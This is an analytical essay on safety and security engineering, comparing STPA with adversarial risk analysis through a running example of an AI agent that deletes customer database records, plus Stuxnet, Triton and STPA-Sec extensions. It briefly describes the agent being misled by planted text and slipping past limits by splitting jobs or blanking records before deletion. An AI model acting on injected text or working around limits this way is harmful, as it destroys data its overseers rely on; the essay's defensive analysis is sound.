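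The version that suits most safeguards is the sequential defend-attack model, in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees what she has done before he chooses. The calculation runs in the opposite direction:

1. The defender lists her possible defences, the attacks open to the attacker, and the outcomes that each combination could have.
2. For each defence, she works out what each attack would be worth to the attacker, by multiplying the value he puts on each outcome by the probability he gives it and adding up the results.
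3. She assumes that he picks the attack worth most to him. Since she does not know his values and probabilities, she describes them by ranges, draws a set of them at random, notes which attack would be best under that set, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is her estimate of p(a | d), the probability of attack *a* once the attacker has seen defence *d*.
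4. She works out what each defence is worth to her, using these probabilities, and chooses the best.

The crucial quantity is p(a | d), the probability of attack a given defence d. The formula that combines threat, vulnerability and consequence uses a single number for threat, but here that number changes with each defence on the list.

Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, describe a simple case in which an attack on a defender's information succeeds with probability 0.8 if the information is unprotected and 0.2 if it is protected. Attacking costs the attacker 100, and success brings him 200. Protection costs the defender 100, and a successful attack costs her 200. Without protection, the attacker's expected gain is 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60, so he attacks. With protection, it is 0.2 × 200 − 100 = −60, so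 he does not. The defender therefore faces an expected loss of 0.8 × 200 = 160 without protection and a certain cost of 100 with it, so she should buy the protection.

Assuming a fixed probability of attack can reverse that answer. Suppose she had assumed a one-half chance of attack whether or not she paid for protection. Her expected cost would seem to be 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 = 80 without protection and 100 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 200 = 120 with it. She would have gone without protection, and the attacker would have attacked. The attacker's ability to react makes the safeguard more valuable here because he can respond to it by giving up, which the three-route calculation did not allow for.

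*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) analyses accidents and attacks together, as Leveson would wish, but models them differently. Its example is a simplified version of a real Spanish company with 60 staff and 90 computers. The paper models fire as a random event, with a probability of about 2.2% a year taken from a city fire brigade's records. It models computer viruses as random too because, although people write them, most spread to whatever they can reach, so their arrival looks like chance to the company. The remaining threat is a competitor who might flood the company's website with traffic to take its customers, and the paper models his attack as a decision.

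Only the highest level of protection stopped the competitor from attacking. The company could buy a service that absorbs hostile traffic, in sizes of 2, 5, 10 or 1,000 gigabits per second. In 1,000 simulated decisions, the competitor always attacked when the company had no protection or one of the three smaller sizes, but never when it had the largest. When he attacked, he most often chose the maximum of 30 attacks. The best package of measures included the largest size, which cost €12,000 a year, compared with €4,800 for the next one down.

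This kind of analysis requires detailed estimates about the attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues had to estimate the competitor's chance of detection (0.2% per attack), his loss if identified (about €2.4 million), the price of hiring the attacking computers, the customers he would gain and his appetite for risk. Several of these estimates came from expert judgement alone. The three best packages scored almost the same, and Rios Insua and colleagues recommend testing whether small changes in the inputs would alter the choice. Brown and Cox cite research on political forecasting in which experts did slightly worse than random guessing at predicting what other nations and leaders would do. If experts are that poor at predicting opponents, this is a problem for adversarial risk analysis too, although the method at least requires analysts to record their uncertainty.

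The defender's task gets harder if the attacker cannot see the defence before he moves. She then has to model his guess about her choice, which depends on what he thinks she guesses about his, and so on. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where she has no more information to use. They cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, outside structured games like chess. Insiders, by contrast, typically know exactly which safeguards exist. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) therefore adds a third move, in which the organisation responds to the attack. If it discovers the theft but not the thief, he stays inside and can try again, whatever new measures it puts in place. The database company would face this problem if it found its backups overwritten and could not tell who had used the password. The right column of the table would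 then fit its situation better than the middle one.

The Spanish case has a more basic limitation for studying route substitution. Rios Insua and colleagues remark that attackers usually move to another target or method once a defence has stopped them, but the competitor in their model can only choose how many times to flood the site. The result that "he never attacked" therefore means only that he never attacked in this way. He might have bribed an employee instead. The calculation can compare only the routes that somebody has given it, and STPA is designed to find routes, so the two methods would complement each other quite well if an organisation were willing to use both.

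### How often attackers switch

Models like these assume that attackers switch when switching benefits them, but the evidence from actual attackers is more mixed. The best-known supporting case is airport security. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model that allowed one type of attack to rise as another fell. After the detectors arrived, hijackings fell and other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors did not protect against, rose. Similarly, fortifying embassies led to fewer seizures of embassy buildings but more assassinations in the long run. The study has no control group, and other things changed at about the same time, such as the agreement on hijackers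 that the United States and Cuba signed in February 1973. But route substitution predicts a rise in the attacks that the new safeguard did not cover, and a general decline in terrorism is hard to reconcile with that rise.

Payment cards provide another example. British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s. According to industry figures, fraud in shops fell from about £219 million in 2004 to about £99 million in 2008. Over the same years, fraud by telephone, post and internet, which does not require the chip, rose from about £151 million to £328 million. Fraud abroad, often in countries whose machines still read the magnetic strip, more than doubled. Total losses rose from about £505 million to £610 million. Online shopping was growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened anyway, and the figures do not show whether the same criminals moved from one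 type of fraud to the other. Even so, a bank that looked only at fraud in shops would have judged the chip a great success and missed the increases elsewhere.

Evidence from ordinary crime shows that blocked attackers do not always go elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder in a particular place, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Crime had moved elsewhere in 26% of the 574 observations where this could be checked. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. Most offenders in such studies probably take an opportunity when they see one, so the findings apply less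 well to an adversary with a fixed target. An evaluation that looks at neighbouring streets will also miss a burglar who goes to another town or takes up fraud.

The payoffs in Wang and Neil's example may explain why the results differ so much. If the attacker on the database also spends 100 on an attack and gains 200 from success, his best route is worth 0.6 × 200 − 100 = 20 to him before the check on the backup status and 0.5 × 200 − 100 = 0 after it. If he also has to spend anything on learning the new method, he would lose by attacking, so a check that seemed to reduce the risk by only 17% stops him. If success is worth 2,000 to him, he can still expect to gain 900 and has good reason to attack. To predict how much route substitution will occur, an engineer therefore has to know something about what the attacker wants and what his other options cost, which Young and Leveson would prefer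 her not to rely on. Switching methods may be easier in software than in burglary, since thousands of people can copy a method that one person has worked out. In tests on AI models, defences that stop a fixed set of attacks often do much worse once the attackers adapt to them.

### What the objection means for STPA

Most of this criticism concerns probabilities, which STPA does not assign. A user of STPA can reply that she never ranked the password route below the stale status page. Her list of loss scenarios includes both. The frequencies of 0.10 and 0.001 that misled the engineer come from a different kind of analysis. If the STPA user prevents every scenario on her list, she ends up in the bottom row of the table, where accidents and attackers are both under control.

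The reply is a good one, but it leaves open how people use the list. Few organisations can build every safeguard at once, so they have to choose which to build first. STPA does not rank the scenarios, so teams rely on their sense of what is plausible, which comes mainly from accidents. A team that drops or postpones the password scenario on that basis is implicitly ranking by accident frequency. Against an adaptive attacker, the order should depend on which routes would still be open after each safeguard is built, which an intent-agnostic ranking does not consider.

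Sorting the fixes by effort and impact, as Klein and colleagues do, does not avoid the difficulty, because a fix's impact depends on whether the harm would come from an accident or an attacker. A safeguard on the password has almost no impact on accidents at any stage. It has no impact on an attacker with one try while the other two routes are open, because he would not need the password, but it has a very large impact once they are closed. No single score for the safeguard can be right in all these cases.

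Scenarios that the analyst never thought of are a problem even if her team drops none of the scenarios it identifies. If she has overlooked the password and protected the two routes she knows about, she estimates 0.012 accidents a year when the true figure is 0.013, a difference too small to notice. But she estimates the one-try attacker's chance of success at 0.06 when it is actually 0.50.

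## When a constraint holds whoever acts

Each safeguard in the three-route calculation sometimes let the attacker through, so he gained by switching to the route where he was most likely to succeed. An STPA user can aim for a stronger safety constraint, one that holds whatever anyone does. An attacker then gains nothing by switching routes, and the engineer doesn't need to know whether there is an attacker. Control theorists have studied such constraints since at least the early 1970s, and their results help show when an engineer can ignore intent even when judging whether her safeguards are sufficient.

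### A guarantee with no motive in it

Let x be the state of the system, which for the database means the live records and all the stored copies. Let S be the set of safe states, here those in which the company can restore every record it has deleted. Let U be the set of all actions that anyone or anything can take, from the agent's delete command to a disk failure. If action u occurs in state x, the next state is f(x, u). The guarantee is:

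For every x in S and every u in U, f(x, u) is in S.

If a system starts in S, each action in U leaves it in S, so it stays in S through any sequence of those actions. The formula has no term for anyone's reasons. The guarantee holds whether the agent misread a stale status page, obeyed a forged notice or tried to free disk space, because its command is in U in each case. It also holds if an attacker changes routes, because the new route consists of actions in U.

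*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) states formally that a set that stays safe under one range of disturbances also stays safe under any smaller range. An engineer who has a guarantee against everything anyone can do therefore needs no separate guarantees against careless staff and thieves.

Most systems stay safe only if a controller keeps responding. The guarantee then needs a command c from a controller that the engineer trusts, such as the program that runs the database, while U contains what everyone else can do, including the agent:

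For every x in S there is a command c such that, for every u in U, f(x, c, u) is in S.

The order matters because the controller has to choose c without knowing u. A set S with this property is a robust control invariant set. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) takes its definition from Dimitri Bertsekas. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) were already designing controllers that keep a system within a given region despite disturbances to its inputs and measurements.

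S is usually smaller than the set of states that look acceptable. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has to stay on a race track. A car heading for the wall at full speed from a few centimetres away is still on the track, but no steering or braking will keep it there, so its state doesn't belong in S. For a system that moves continuously, under some mathematical conditions, an engineer can check a candidate set by showing that at each point on its edge, some available command moves the system inwards or along the edge. The engineer then doesn't have to follow every possible path.

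### The disturbance as an opponent

Reachability analysis finds the safe set by working backwards from the unsafe states. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) compute a whole set of dangerous starting points at once, whereas a simulation checks only one course of events at a time. They treat the problem as a game in which player I steers the system away from the unsafe states and player II steers it towards them. The backward reachable set contains every state from which player II can force the system into an unsafe state within a given time, whatever player I does.

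In one example, the unsafe states are those in which two aircraft are within five miles of each other. The backward reachable set extends many miles in front of an aircraft but not far behind it, because the aircraft always moves forward. If the aircraft start outside this set, Player I can keep them more than five miles apart for the given time. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) connects backward reachability to invariance. Once the controller's behaviour is fixed, the states from which the system can reach only safe states form the largest robustly invariant set.

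Player II can be a hostile pilot, a bounded disturbance such as a gust of wind, or a number in the model that the engineers don't know exactly. The mathematics is the same in each case, which is the best support in control theory for Leveson's position. But STPA treats an attacker like any other disturbance, whereas Mitchell and colleagues model even the wind as an opponent. They also let player II see player I's current move before choosing, because they would rather overstate the danger than understate it.

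This caution can make the safe set needlessly small, because the method treats an unknown constant as if an opponent could change it from one moment to the next. Computing time and memory also grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three variables interactively and four or five slowly. Nobody is likely to compute the safe set of a customer database this way, so its engineer has to build the system so that she can see the guarantee holds.

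One such design is a safety filter, a supervisory program that checks another controller's commands and overrides the unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues describe its parts as a monitor that decides whether a proposed command preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, and a rule for intervening. The filter works without information about what the other controller is trying to achieve. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calls such filters "policy-agnostic", but adds that while a program may learn which disturbance would be worst, the designers have already fixed the range from which it chooses.

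### A store the agent cannot alter

Suppose the company changes the database to copy a record's current version to a separate store before carrying out any delete command. The store keeps every entry permanently, and neither the agent nor the engineer can change or remove one. The storage company keeps copies in several places, so a disk failure doesn't destroy the entries. The company can restore anything the agent deletes, whatever the reason for the deletion. The stale status page, the planted text and the disk-space target can all still cause a bad deletion, but the deletion no longer puts the system into H-1.

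A simpler design would let the agent delete records only after it has reported that the backup is current. This rule stops the agent with the disk-space target, provided it reports honestly, because it knows that the backup hasn't run. In the other two cases the agent honestly reports something false, so the rule doesn't stop the deletion. U also includes reporting a current backup when there is none. To get a guarantee, the engineer would have to remove this action from U. She could justify that only by assuming something about what the agent believes and is trying to do, so the analysis would no longer leave out intent.

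Sometimes no rule for the controller can provide the guarantee. Suppose the backup has room for the database to grow by another 100 gigabytes, and the agent can safely remove at most 10 gigabytes a day. The agent keeps up with the 6 gigabytes a day that customers normally add. But if an outsider can open enough accounts to bring the total to 12, the database can grow by 2 gigabytes a day even if the agent does everything right, and use up the room in 50 days.

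Trodden and colleagues derive general conditions of this kind for linear systems. They use the system's dynamics and the limits on its state and controls to calculate a disturbance size above which no control law can keep the system within its limits. Below that size, the conditions don't show whether any control law can. They point out that an operator facing a larger disturbance can't keep the system safe even if she detects the attack. In the database example, the engineer may know exactly who is opening the accounts and still run out of room. She needs a cap on new accounts, which shrinks U for everyone.

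### Actions missing from the list

The guarantee is only as good as U. If the password missing from the control structure also opens the store's administration page, the engineer's proof is still valid for the system she modelled, but it doesn't cover the one the company is running.

StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) explain in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* why the list tends to be too short in industrial plants. Safety calculations assume that the system doesn't change much over time and that the people who work with it are honest. An attacker can change the system, for instance by plugging in a device that adds a wireless connection its designers never intended. He may also find actions in the software that nobody meant to put there. In one common type of flaw, a program that receives more data than it expects overwrites an unrelated part of its memory. Designers work with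 simplified descriptions of their components, so a flaw like this doesn't appear at the level where an analyst would draw a control structure.

In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues start with an assurance case for a paper coffee cup, which is a structured argument that the cup is safe. The argument assumes that nobody has built toxic material into the cup, which is reasonable for accidents but not if somebody wants to poison customers. They go through the finished argument and mark every assumption that malice could make false. For storage, the original argument required protection from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, and a weekly check. The revised one adds restricted access, vetted staff, protection against tampering, and a second person at the weekly check. They say they don't completely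 agree that malicious behaviour is no different from inadvertent behaviour.

A user of STPA would reply that the control structure was wrong and that she should add the missing arrow. She can also make the list less important with a single gate that accepts a few permitted commands and rejects everything else, so that most actions nobody thought of have no effect. This is a strong defence, but the gate is also software and may have flaws. StJohn-Green and Wetherill conclude that the top-down approach arguably needs a bottom-up one alongside it, to deal with vulnerabilities as people discover them. The risk can change overnight when someone finds a flaw, even if nothing in the plant has changed.

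### Forged feedback and the two halves of Stuxnet

A controller that chooses c according to x needs the true value of x. Trodden and colleagues assume it has this, but forged feedback can make that assumption false. If an attacker can shift a reading only a little, the controller can choose a command that is safe in every state consistent with the reading. If the attacker can replace the reading altogether, it gives no information about x, so the controller needs one command that is safe in every state in S. A refinery usually has such a command, because it can shut down, but an aircraft in flight does not. The database can refuse all deletions, which protects it from H-1, but after some weeks it will outgrow its backup and enter H-2.

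Stuxnet is the usual example of forged feedback. In Young and Leveson's short account, the automated controller's process model showed the centrifuges spinning more slowly than they were. The controller ordered them to speed up when they were already at maximum speed, which damaged them. The account fits STPA neatly, since a false process model leads to an unsafe command.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, gives a different account, based on an analysis of the code and of the plant. He found two separate attacks on two separate control systems:

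- **The pressure attack** was aimed at the system that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. The malware placed itself between the controller and the equipment, recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them during the attack. The operators' screens showed normal operation. The legitimate program kept running on the false readings, but its commands no longer had any effect.
- **The speed attack** came later and was aimed at the system that drove the rotors. It replayed nothing. The malware suspended the legitimate program and issued its own speed commands. Any screen that showed the speed would have kept showing the last value from before the attack, because nothing was updating it.

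Langner says the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that the replayed readings were part of the speed attack. Young and Leveson don't mention replay, but their account has a similar problem, because on Langner's evidence no controller acting on false information ordered the rotors to speed up. This affects the repair, because a better speed sensor would help if the controller had false information, but even a perfect sensor connected to it would have made no difference if its program wasn't running. The analyst needs a loss scenario in which somebody else issues the command. STPA allows such scenarios, as Leveson's example of an injected brake command shows.

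The people at the plant did have a false picture, so Young and Leveson's general point about feedback still holds. Information that didn't pass through the infected controller would have helped them. Langner thinks that staff could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Leveson's mechanical speed limiter would have prevented excessive speed, but not excess pressure or the slowing of the rotors, which was also part of the speed attack. Nobody knows how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner notes that the problems reported from the plant in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

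In STPA, analysts already consider wrong feedback in every control loop, and some later extensions specifically prompt them to consider forged feedback. An analyst who does this will see that she needs a second source of information. To decide how separate the two sources must be, she has to estimate which systems one intruder could reach.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers often rely on two imperfect safeguards instead of one perfect one. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). But even accidental failures may not be independent. If one in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a power cut, both safeguards fail about 0.1% of the time, ten times as often.

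An attacker can make two safeguards fail together much more often than independent faults would. Suppose a single administrator's password switches off both safeguards, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting it. Both safeguards then fail in 5% of attacks, at a moment the attacker chooses, compared with 0.01% for independent faults. Separate passwords would reduce this to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, but only if stealing one doesn't help the attacker steal the other. An attacker who finds one password in an administrator's files may well find the second there too.

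StJohn-Green and Wetherill describe the same problem in a storage tank. The tank overflows only if both the control system and the safety system fail, which should rarely happen by chance. But a disgruntled employee who knows the instruments and can get to them could disable both relatively easily. StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn that safety engineers who count layers of protection may be counting on an independence that an adversary can undermine. They are also wary of vendors who combine control and safety in one system and claim that the two remain independent enough. Whether that is true depends on the combined system's flaws and what adversaries can do with them, neither of which the vendor knows.

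A careful STPA control structure shows when two safeguards receive commands or information from the same source, as the database agent and the engineer do when they read the same status page. It would not show that two safeguards from different manufacturers contain the same faulty software.

### The safeguard as target and as tool

An attacker can target the safeguard itself. In the coffee cup example, a feature of the lid prevents spills when someone knocks the cup over. Bandur and colleagues point out that a malicious person could damage this feature without the customer noticing. The next accidental knock, which would have been harmless, would then cause a harmful spill.

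The best-documented industrial case is Triton, malware aimed at a refinery's safety system, which monitors the plant separately from the ordinary controls and shuts it down if conditions become dangerous. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (March 2022) describes an indictment alleging that attackers broke into a refinery outside the United States between May and September 2017. According to the indictment, they designed the malware to stop the safety system from working while the system appeared to operate normally, but the malware caused a fault and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The release says that an indictment is not proof of guilt. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) also describes the malware as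 designed to make safety systems stop operating or operate unsafely.

The control loop explains why the attack was so dangerous. Disabling a safety system does no harm while the plant is running well, just as H-1 does no harm until a customer calls, but it leaves the plant with no protection against the next fault or a second attack on the ordinary controls. StJohn-Green and Wetherill think an adversary would make such a large investment only as a step towards something bigger, such as a major accident. They also suggest that the attackers made a mistake, which the system's integrity checks detected. The fallback of shutting down therefore worked, but the case is weak evidence that it would work against attackers who made no mistake.

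A safeguard can also be used to do harm, as the reinforced cockpit door was on the Germanwings flight. Stuxnet's pressure attack used valves installed to isolate failing centrifuges. The database's permanent store has a similar weakness. An outsider could fill it by getting the agent to create and delete records repeatedly. If the database then blocks further deletions, it will outgrow its backup, and if it allows them, it loses records.

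STPA deals with this quite well if the analyst includes the safeguards in the control structure and asks the same questions about them as about any other controller, such as who can change the safety system's program and when that would be unsafe. After the Triton attack, at least one vendor advised customers not to leave the safety system permanently connected to the control network. Disconnecting it removes a group of actions from U, whoever might have taken them. The analysis would probably have led to this advice without an attack, although engineers who trust their colleagues are less likely to ask who might reprogram a safety system.

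### Harm in acceptable steps

The database agent can delete 4,500 records in a day without asking anyone if it runs five jobs of 900, because each job is under the limit of 1,000 records. A worse sequence gets around the permanent store. The agent is allowed to edit records, so it can replace a customer's details with blanks and then delete the record. The store correctly saves the current version, which is now blank. The company loses the details even though no step breaks the safety constraint as worded.

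Either sequence could happen by accident. A faulty clean-up script might blank thousands of telephone numbers weeks before anyone deletes the accounts. But an attacker can choose the steps for their combined effect. Trodden and colleagues cite earlier work in which arbitrarily small but well-chosen disturbances push a control system past its limits. StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine a series of commands to pumps that sets up an oscillation while the sensors also misread. Langner believes Stuxnet's pressure attack was probably meant to put extra stress on the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack.

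The guarantee also covers sequences of actions, because if no single step can take the system out of S, no series of steps can. The gap arises when the engineer limits individual actions without checking that S excludes the harmful result. She can replace the limit on each job with a limit on the day's total. She can also redefine S to include only states in which the company can restore earlier versions of a record, and have the store save a copy before every edit. An analyst could find the gap by going back to the loss she started from, without considering attackers.

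### What the engineer has to know about an opponent

Better modelling is enough, or nearly enough, when the company already has the information it needs. An engineer can find out the combined effect of edits and deletions, who can reprogram a safeguard, and which safeguards share a password or a status page. She may be more likely to look if she imagines an enemy, but the repair doesn't depend on who the enemy is.

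The analyst needs outside knowledge of what attackers can do to judge which unmodelled actions are possible, which readings an intruder could forge together, and whether supposedly separate safeguards share a hidden flaw. She can get much of this knowledge from vulnerability reports and from people she hires to attack the system, without learning what any particular attacker wants. Young and Leveson therefore have a stronger case for setting aside motive than for hoping to need less threat intelligence. That hope is reasonable at the start of an analysis, but anyone who claims that U is complete is making a claim about every attacker's capabilities.

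Motive becomes important when the guarantee is impossible or costs too much. The company may decide that it can't pay for storage that keeps everything, or that a cap on new accounts would turn away too many customers. It then has to settle for safeguards that work most of the time, and must again consider what an attacker wants and what else he could try.

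## Methods that put the attacker back into the analysis

Ordinary STPA gives engineers who have to settle for imperfect safeguards little help in predicting what an attacker will do. Several extensions try to provide that help, and they differ mainly in how early the analyst considers the attacker. In STPA-Sec, this happens at the last step, where the attacker is one more possible cause of an unsafe command. In later methods, it happens when the analyst draws the map of the system, or even before. One method instead sorts errors so that the analyst seldom has to ask who caused them.

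### Hostile causes in the last step

*A STAMP-based ontology approach to support safety and security analyses* (Pereira, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes STPA-Sec as beginning with a mission statement, in which the analyst writes what the system is to do, by what means and to what end. For the customer database this might be "keep the customer records accurate, by removing duplicates and closed accounts, so that staff can serve customers who call". She then names the losses and the system states that lead to them. She calls these states vulnerabilities rather than hazards (Yu et al., 2021, *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*), but uses them in the same way. The remaining steps follow ordinary STPA, with hostile causes added to the loss scenarios.

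Pereira and colleagues analysed equipment added to an aircraft so that pilots and maintenance staff can load flight plans, databases and software wirelessly from a portable device. One unsafe control action is the pilot downloading the wrong database. In the accidental scenario, the server lists several databases and the pilot doesn't know which one fits the aircraft. In one hostile scenario, an adversary impersonates the server and sends a different file. In another, the adversary has altered the application on the device so that it offers the wrong database. The recommendations are to train the pilot, to set up a secure channel between device and server, and to have the device check its own configuration file. Each recommendation addresses one cause and does little about the other two, as with the three repairs for the database agent.

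Yu et al. list several systems that analysts have studied with STPA-Sec, including a gas turbine in a utilities plant, an imagined space system, a small reconnaissance drone and over-the-air software updates for cars. They also relay problems that engineers had reported by 2016 after trying it on a hybrid vehicle's battery management system. Besides the lack of guidance for finding intentional scenarios, the engineers found that STPA-Sec left out data exchanges not directly connected with controlling the process, and that it couldn't cover properties such as confidentiality, which matter for security even when nobody's safety is at stake.

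The battery engineers proposed improvements and reported that these made high-level security scenarios easier to identify. The improvements included guide words, which are short prompts that an analyst applies to each part of the control loop. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, quote "tampered feedback", "injection of manipulated control algorithm" and "intentional congestion of feedback path". In the database case, these prompts would lead an analyst to consider a forged backup status, someone rewriting the agent's instructions, and a flood of traffic that keeps the status page from updating. They are more specific than the handbook's question about adversaries, so they probably help an engineer with no experience of attacking systems.

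### What a catalogue of attacks adds

Pereira and colleagues thought engineers without a security background needed still more help, so they built a software tool around an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts and their relations. The catalogue links causes in the control loop, such as a wrong input or a missing message, to the kinds of attack that could produce them and to countermeasures. For example, an engineer who selects "system modification" sees the causes this attack can produce and writes a scenario for each one that fits.

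They also tested the tool, in a study closer to a controlled comparison than the others of these extensions. Two engineers from the same group, with similar expertise and a good knowledge of the aircraft system, wrote loss scenarios from the same losses, hazards and list of 60 unsafe control actions. The engineer who used STPA-Sec alone identified 47 threat scenarios and had none for 16 of the actions. The engineer who also used the tool identified 78 and had at least one for every action.

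Pereira and colleagues counted four kinds of attack among the 31 extra scenarios: 12 in which somebody alters software or data, 9 denials of service, 5 cases of eavesdropping and 5 of impersonation. The tool gave no advantage with accidental causes, partly because nobody had entered any in the catalogue. The engineer without the tool attributed some omissions to unfamiliarity with the type of attack involved.

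This is good evidence that a list of attacks helps people find the attacks on the list, but weaker evidence that it helps against an opponent who invents a new one. A catalogue compiled before the British cash-machine fraud would presumably not have contained it. Pereira and colleagues accept that any such method is limited to the knowledge put into it. They also say that linking causes to attacks is difficult and requires cybersecurity experts. The method therefore still needs the threat intelligence that Young and Leveson hoped to rely on less, although the experts supply it once and other engineers can then reuse it.

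The experiment used only one engineer per method, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the person. The totals also include repetition. For example, the same two scenarios, one with radio interference and one with malware that blocks the connection, appear word for word under two different commands. Pereira and colleagues expect the engineer to merge similar scenarios, so 78 overstates how many different attacks the tool found.

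Against an adaptive attacker, the 16 uncovered actions matter more than the 31 extra scenarios. An extra scenario for an action that already has several may lead to the same safeguard, but an action with no scenario may get no safeguard, and an attacker needs only one such gap. Sixty may also be the wrong total to compare the 16 with, because several of the 60 actions are worded to include something about the cause. The table of unsafe control actions has separate rows for downloading a "corrupted" database and a "tampered" one, so it included an attacker before either engineer started. Under the STPA Handbook's rule, both rows would describe only a database with the wrong contents.

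### Looking for what the map left out

More prompts in the last step can't help if the control structure omits a connection, such as the password that lets the database agent overwrite the backup files. In STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, the analyst still draws the abstract control structure but then maps it to the real components that carry it out. Altawairqi and Maarek describe this added layer as a model of the attack surface, the points where an outsider can get at the system.

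In the database example, the control structure has a single arrow from the backup job to the stored copies. If the analyst has to say what that arrow consists of, she will list a program, a network connection, a storage account and the account's password. She can then ask where the password is kept and who else can read it. STPA-SafeSec thus brings security into the control structure before the analyst looks for causes, but the control structure still leaves out the attacker's motive.

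Altawairqi and Maarek say that STPA-SafeSec also gives guidance on how constraints from the security analysis could affect safety. Suppose, for example, that the company locks the agent out of the database after three failed logins. This keeps out a thief who is guessing passwords, but it also lets anyone stop the agent from removing duplicates by entering three wrong passwords on purpose. The database would then outgrow its backup and enter H-2. An analyst would miss this if they treated the lockout only as a safeguard and not also as a command that could be unsafe.

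Yu et al. make a more radical change with STPA-DFSec, which replaces the control structure with a diagram of data flows between functions such as "encrypt", "transmit" and "validate". A control structure tends to leave out information that nobody uses to control anything. When a workshop updates a car's software, for instance, STPA-Sec leads the analyst to ask whether the car might accept an illegal request, but not directly whether somebody is eavesdropping. In STPA-DFSec, the analyst asks what happens if each function doesn't run, runs in a harmful way, or takes too long. She then looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, whatever calls it, the computing resources it needs and the links between functions.

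Yu et al. tried both STPA-DFSec and STPA-Sec on a Bluetooth key that lets a driver lock and unlock a car with a smartphone. Intent enters this analysis almost at the start, because they assume that the key works properly unless somebody interferes with it, and set aside random failures and development errors. Intent also appears in the third step, where one of the insecure behaviours is that the phone encrypts data with a forged key. The word "forged" describes how the wrong key got there, which STPA would leave until the fourth step.

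Yu et al. call the car key a toy example and give no totals, but they do match up individual findings. STPA-Sec produced the scenario that somebody maliciously modifies the phone's software. STPA-DFSec divided the same ground into three scenarios:

- The phone skips the encryption but reports that it has done it.
- Somebody replaces the valid key with a forged one.
- Somebody changes the encryption algorithm.

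The STPA-DFSec scenarios are more useful to a designer, since a check on the key would not reveal that the phone had skipped the encryption. STPA-Sec also identified the problem, but in less detail. Conversely, one STPA-DFSec scenario can correspond to several in STPA-Sec, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same encryption and radio link. Each of those STPA-Sec scenarios has a different practical consequence for the driver.

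The case also weakens the complaint that STPA-Sec can't deal with confidentiality. Its analysis of the car key found that registration could leak the account name and password, and gave three causes: no protection on the phone, eavesdropping in transit, and no protection at the server. It probably found this leak because both analyses began from the same list of vulnerabilities, which included leaks of sensitive information. STPA-Sec may cover much of what critics find lacking in it if stakeholders include leaks among the losses at the outset. The data flow diagram would still be better at showing where a leak could happen.

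### An autonomous boat, analysed twice

Torkildson and colleagues combined STPA-Sec with threat modelling, in which security engineers diagram a system to work out how somebody could attack it. They studied a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. In 2018 they had already used STPA and STPA-Sec to analyse four commands, which set the boat's position, speed and course and controlled access to its systems. In a typical hostile scenario, a speed command arrives too late because somebody has jammed the WiFi. They then used five kinds of diagram to look for further threats.

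| Technique | What the analyst draws | Threats beyond STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | Where data enters, moves and is stored | 5 |
| Misuse cases | What users do with the system and how somebody could abuse it | 2 |
| Attack tree | An attacker's goal and the ways to reach it | 1 |
| Business process diagram | The tasks in an operation and their order | 1 |
| Socio-technical security model | Who depends on whom for which service or information | 0 |

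The five threats from the data flow diagram mostly concerned missing encryption between components. The process diagram exposed the threat of a malicious operator who installs a keylogger and so learns how the boat manoeuvres and what cargo it carries. The numbers are too small to rank the lower four techniques, but they suggest that STPA-Sec's main gap on this boat was the movement of data, as Yu et al. expected.

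Torkildson and colleagues also changed the order of the analysis, drawing the data flows and looking for threats before listing the unsafe control actions. The new diagram contained links that their earlier one lacked, including a 4G connection that plays no direct part in steering the boat. Leaving out that connection was the same kind of omission as leaving out the database agent's password, and they found it because they were thinking about data rather than control.

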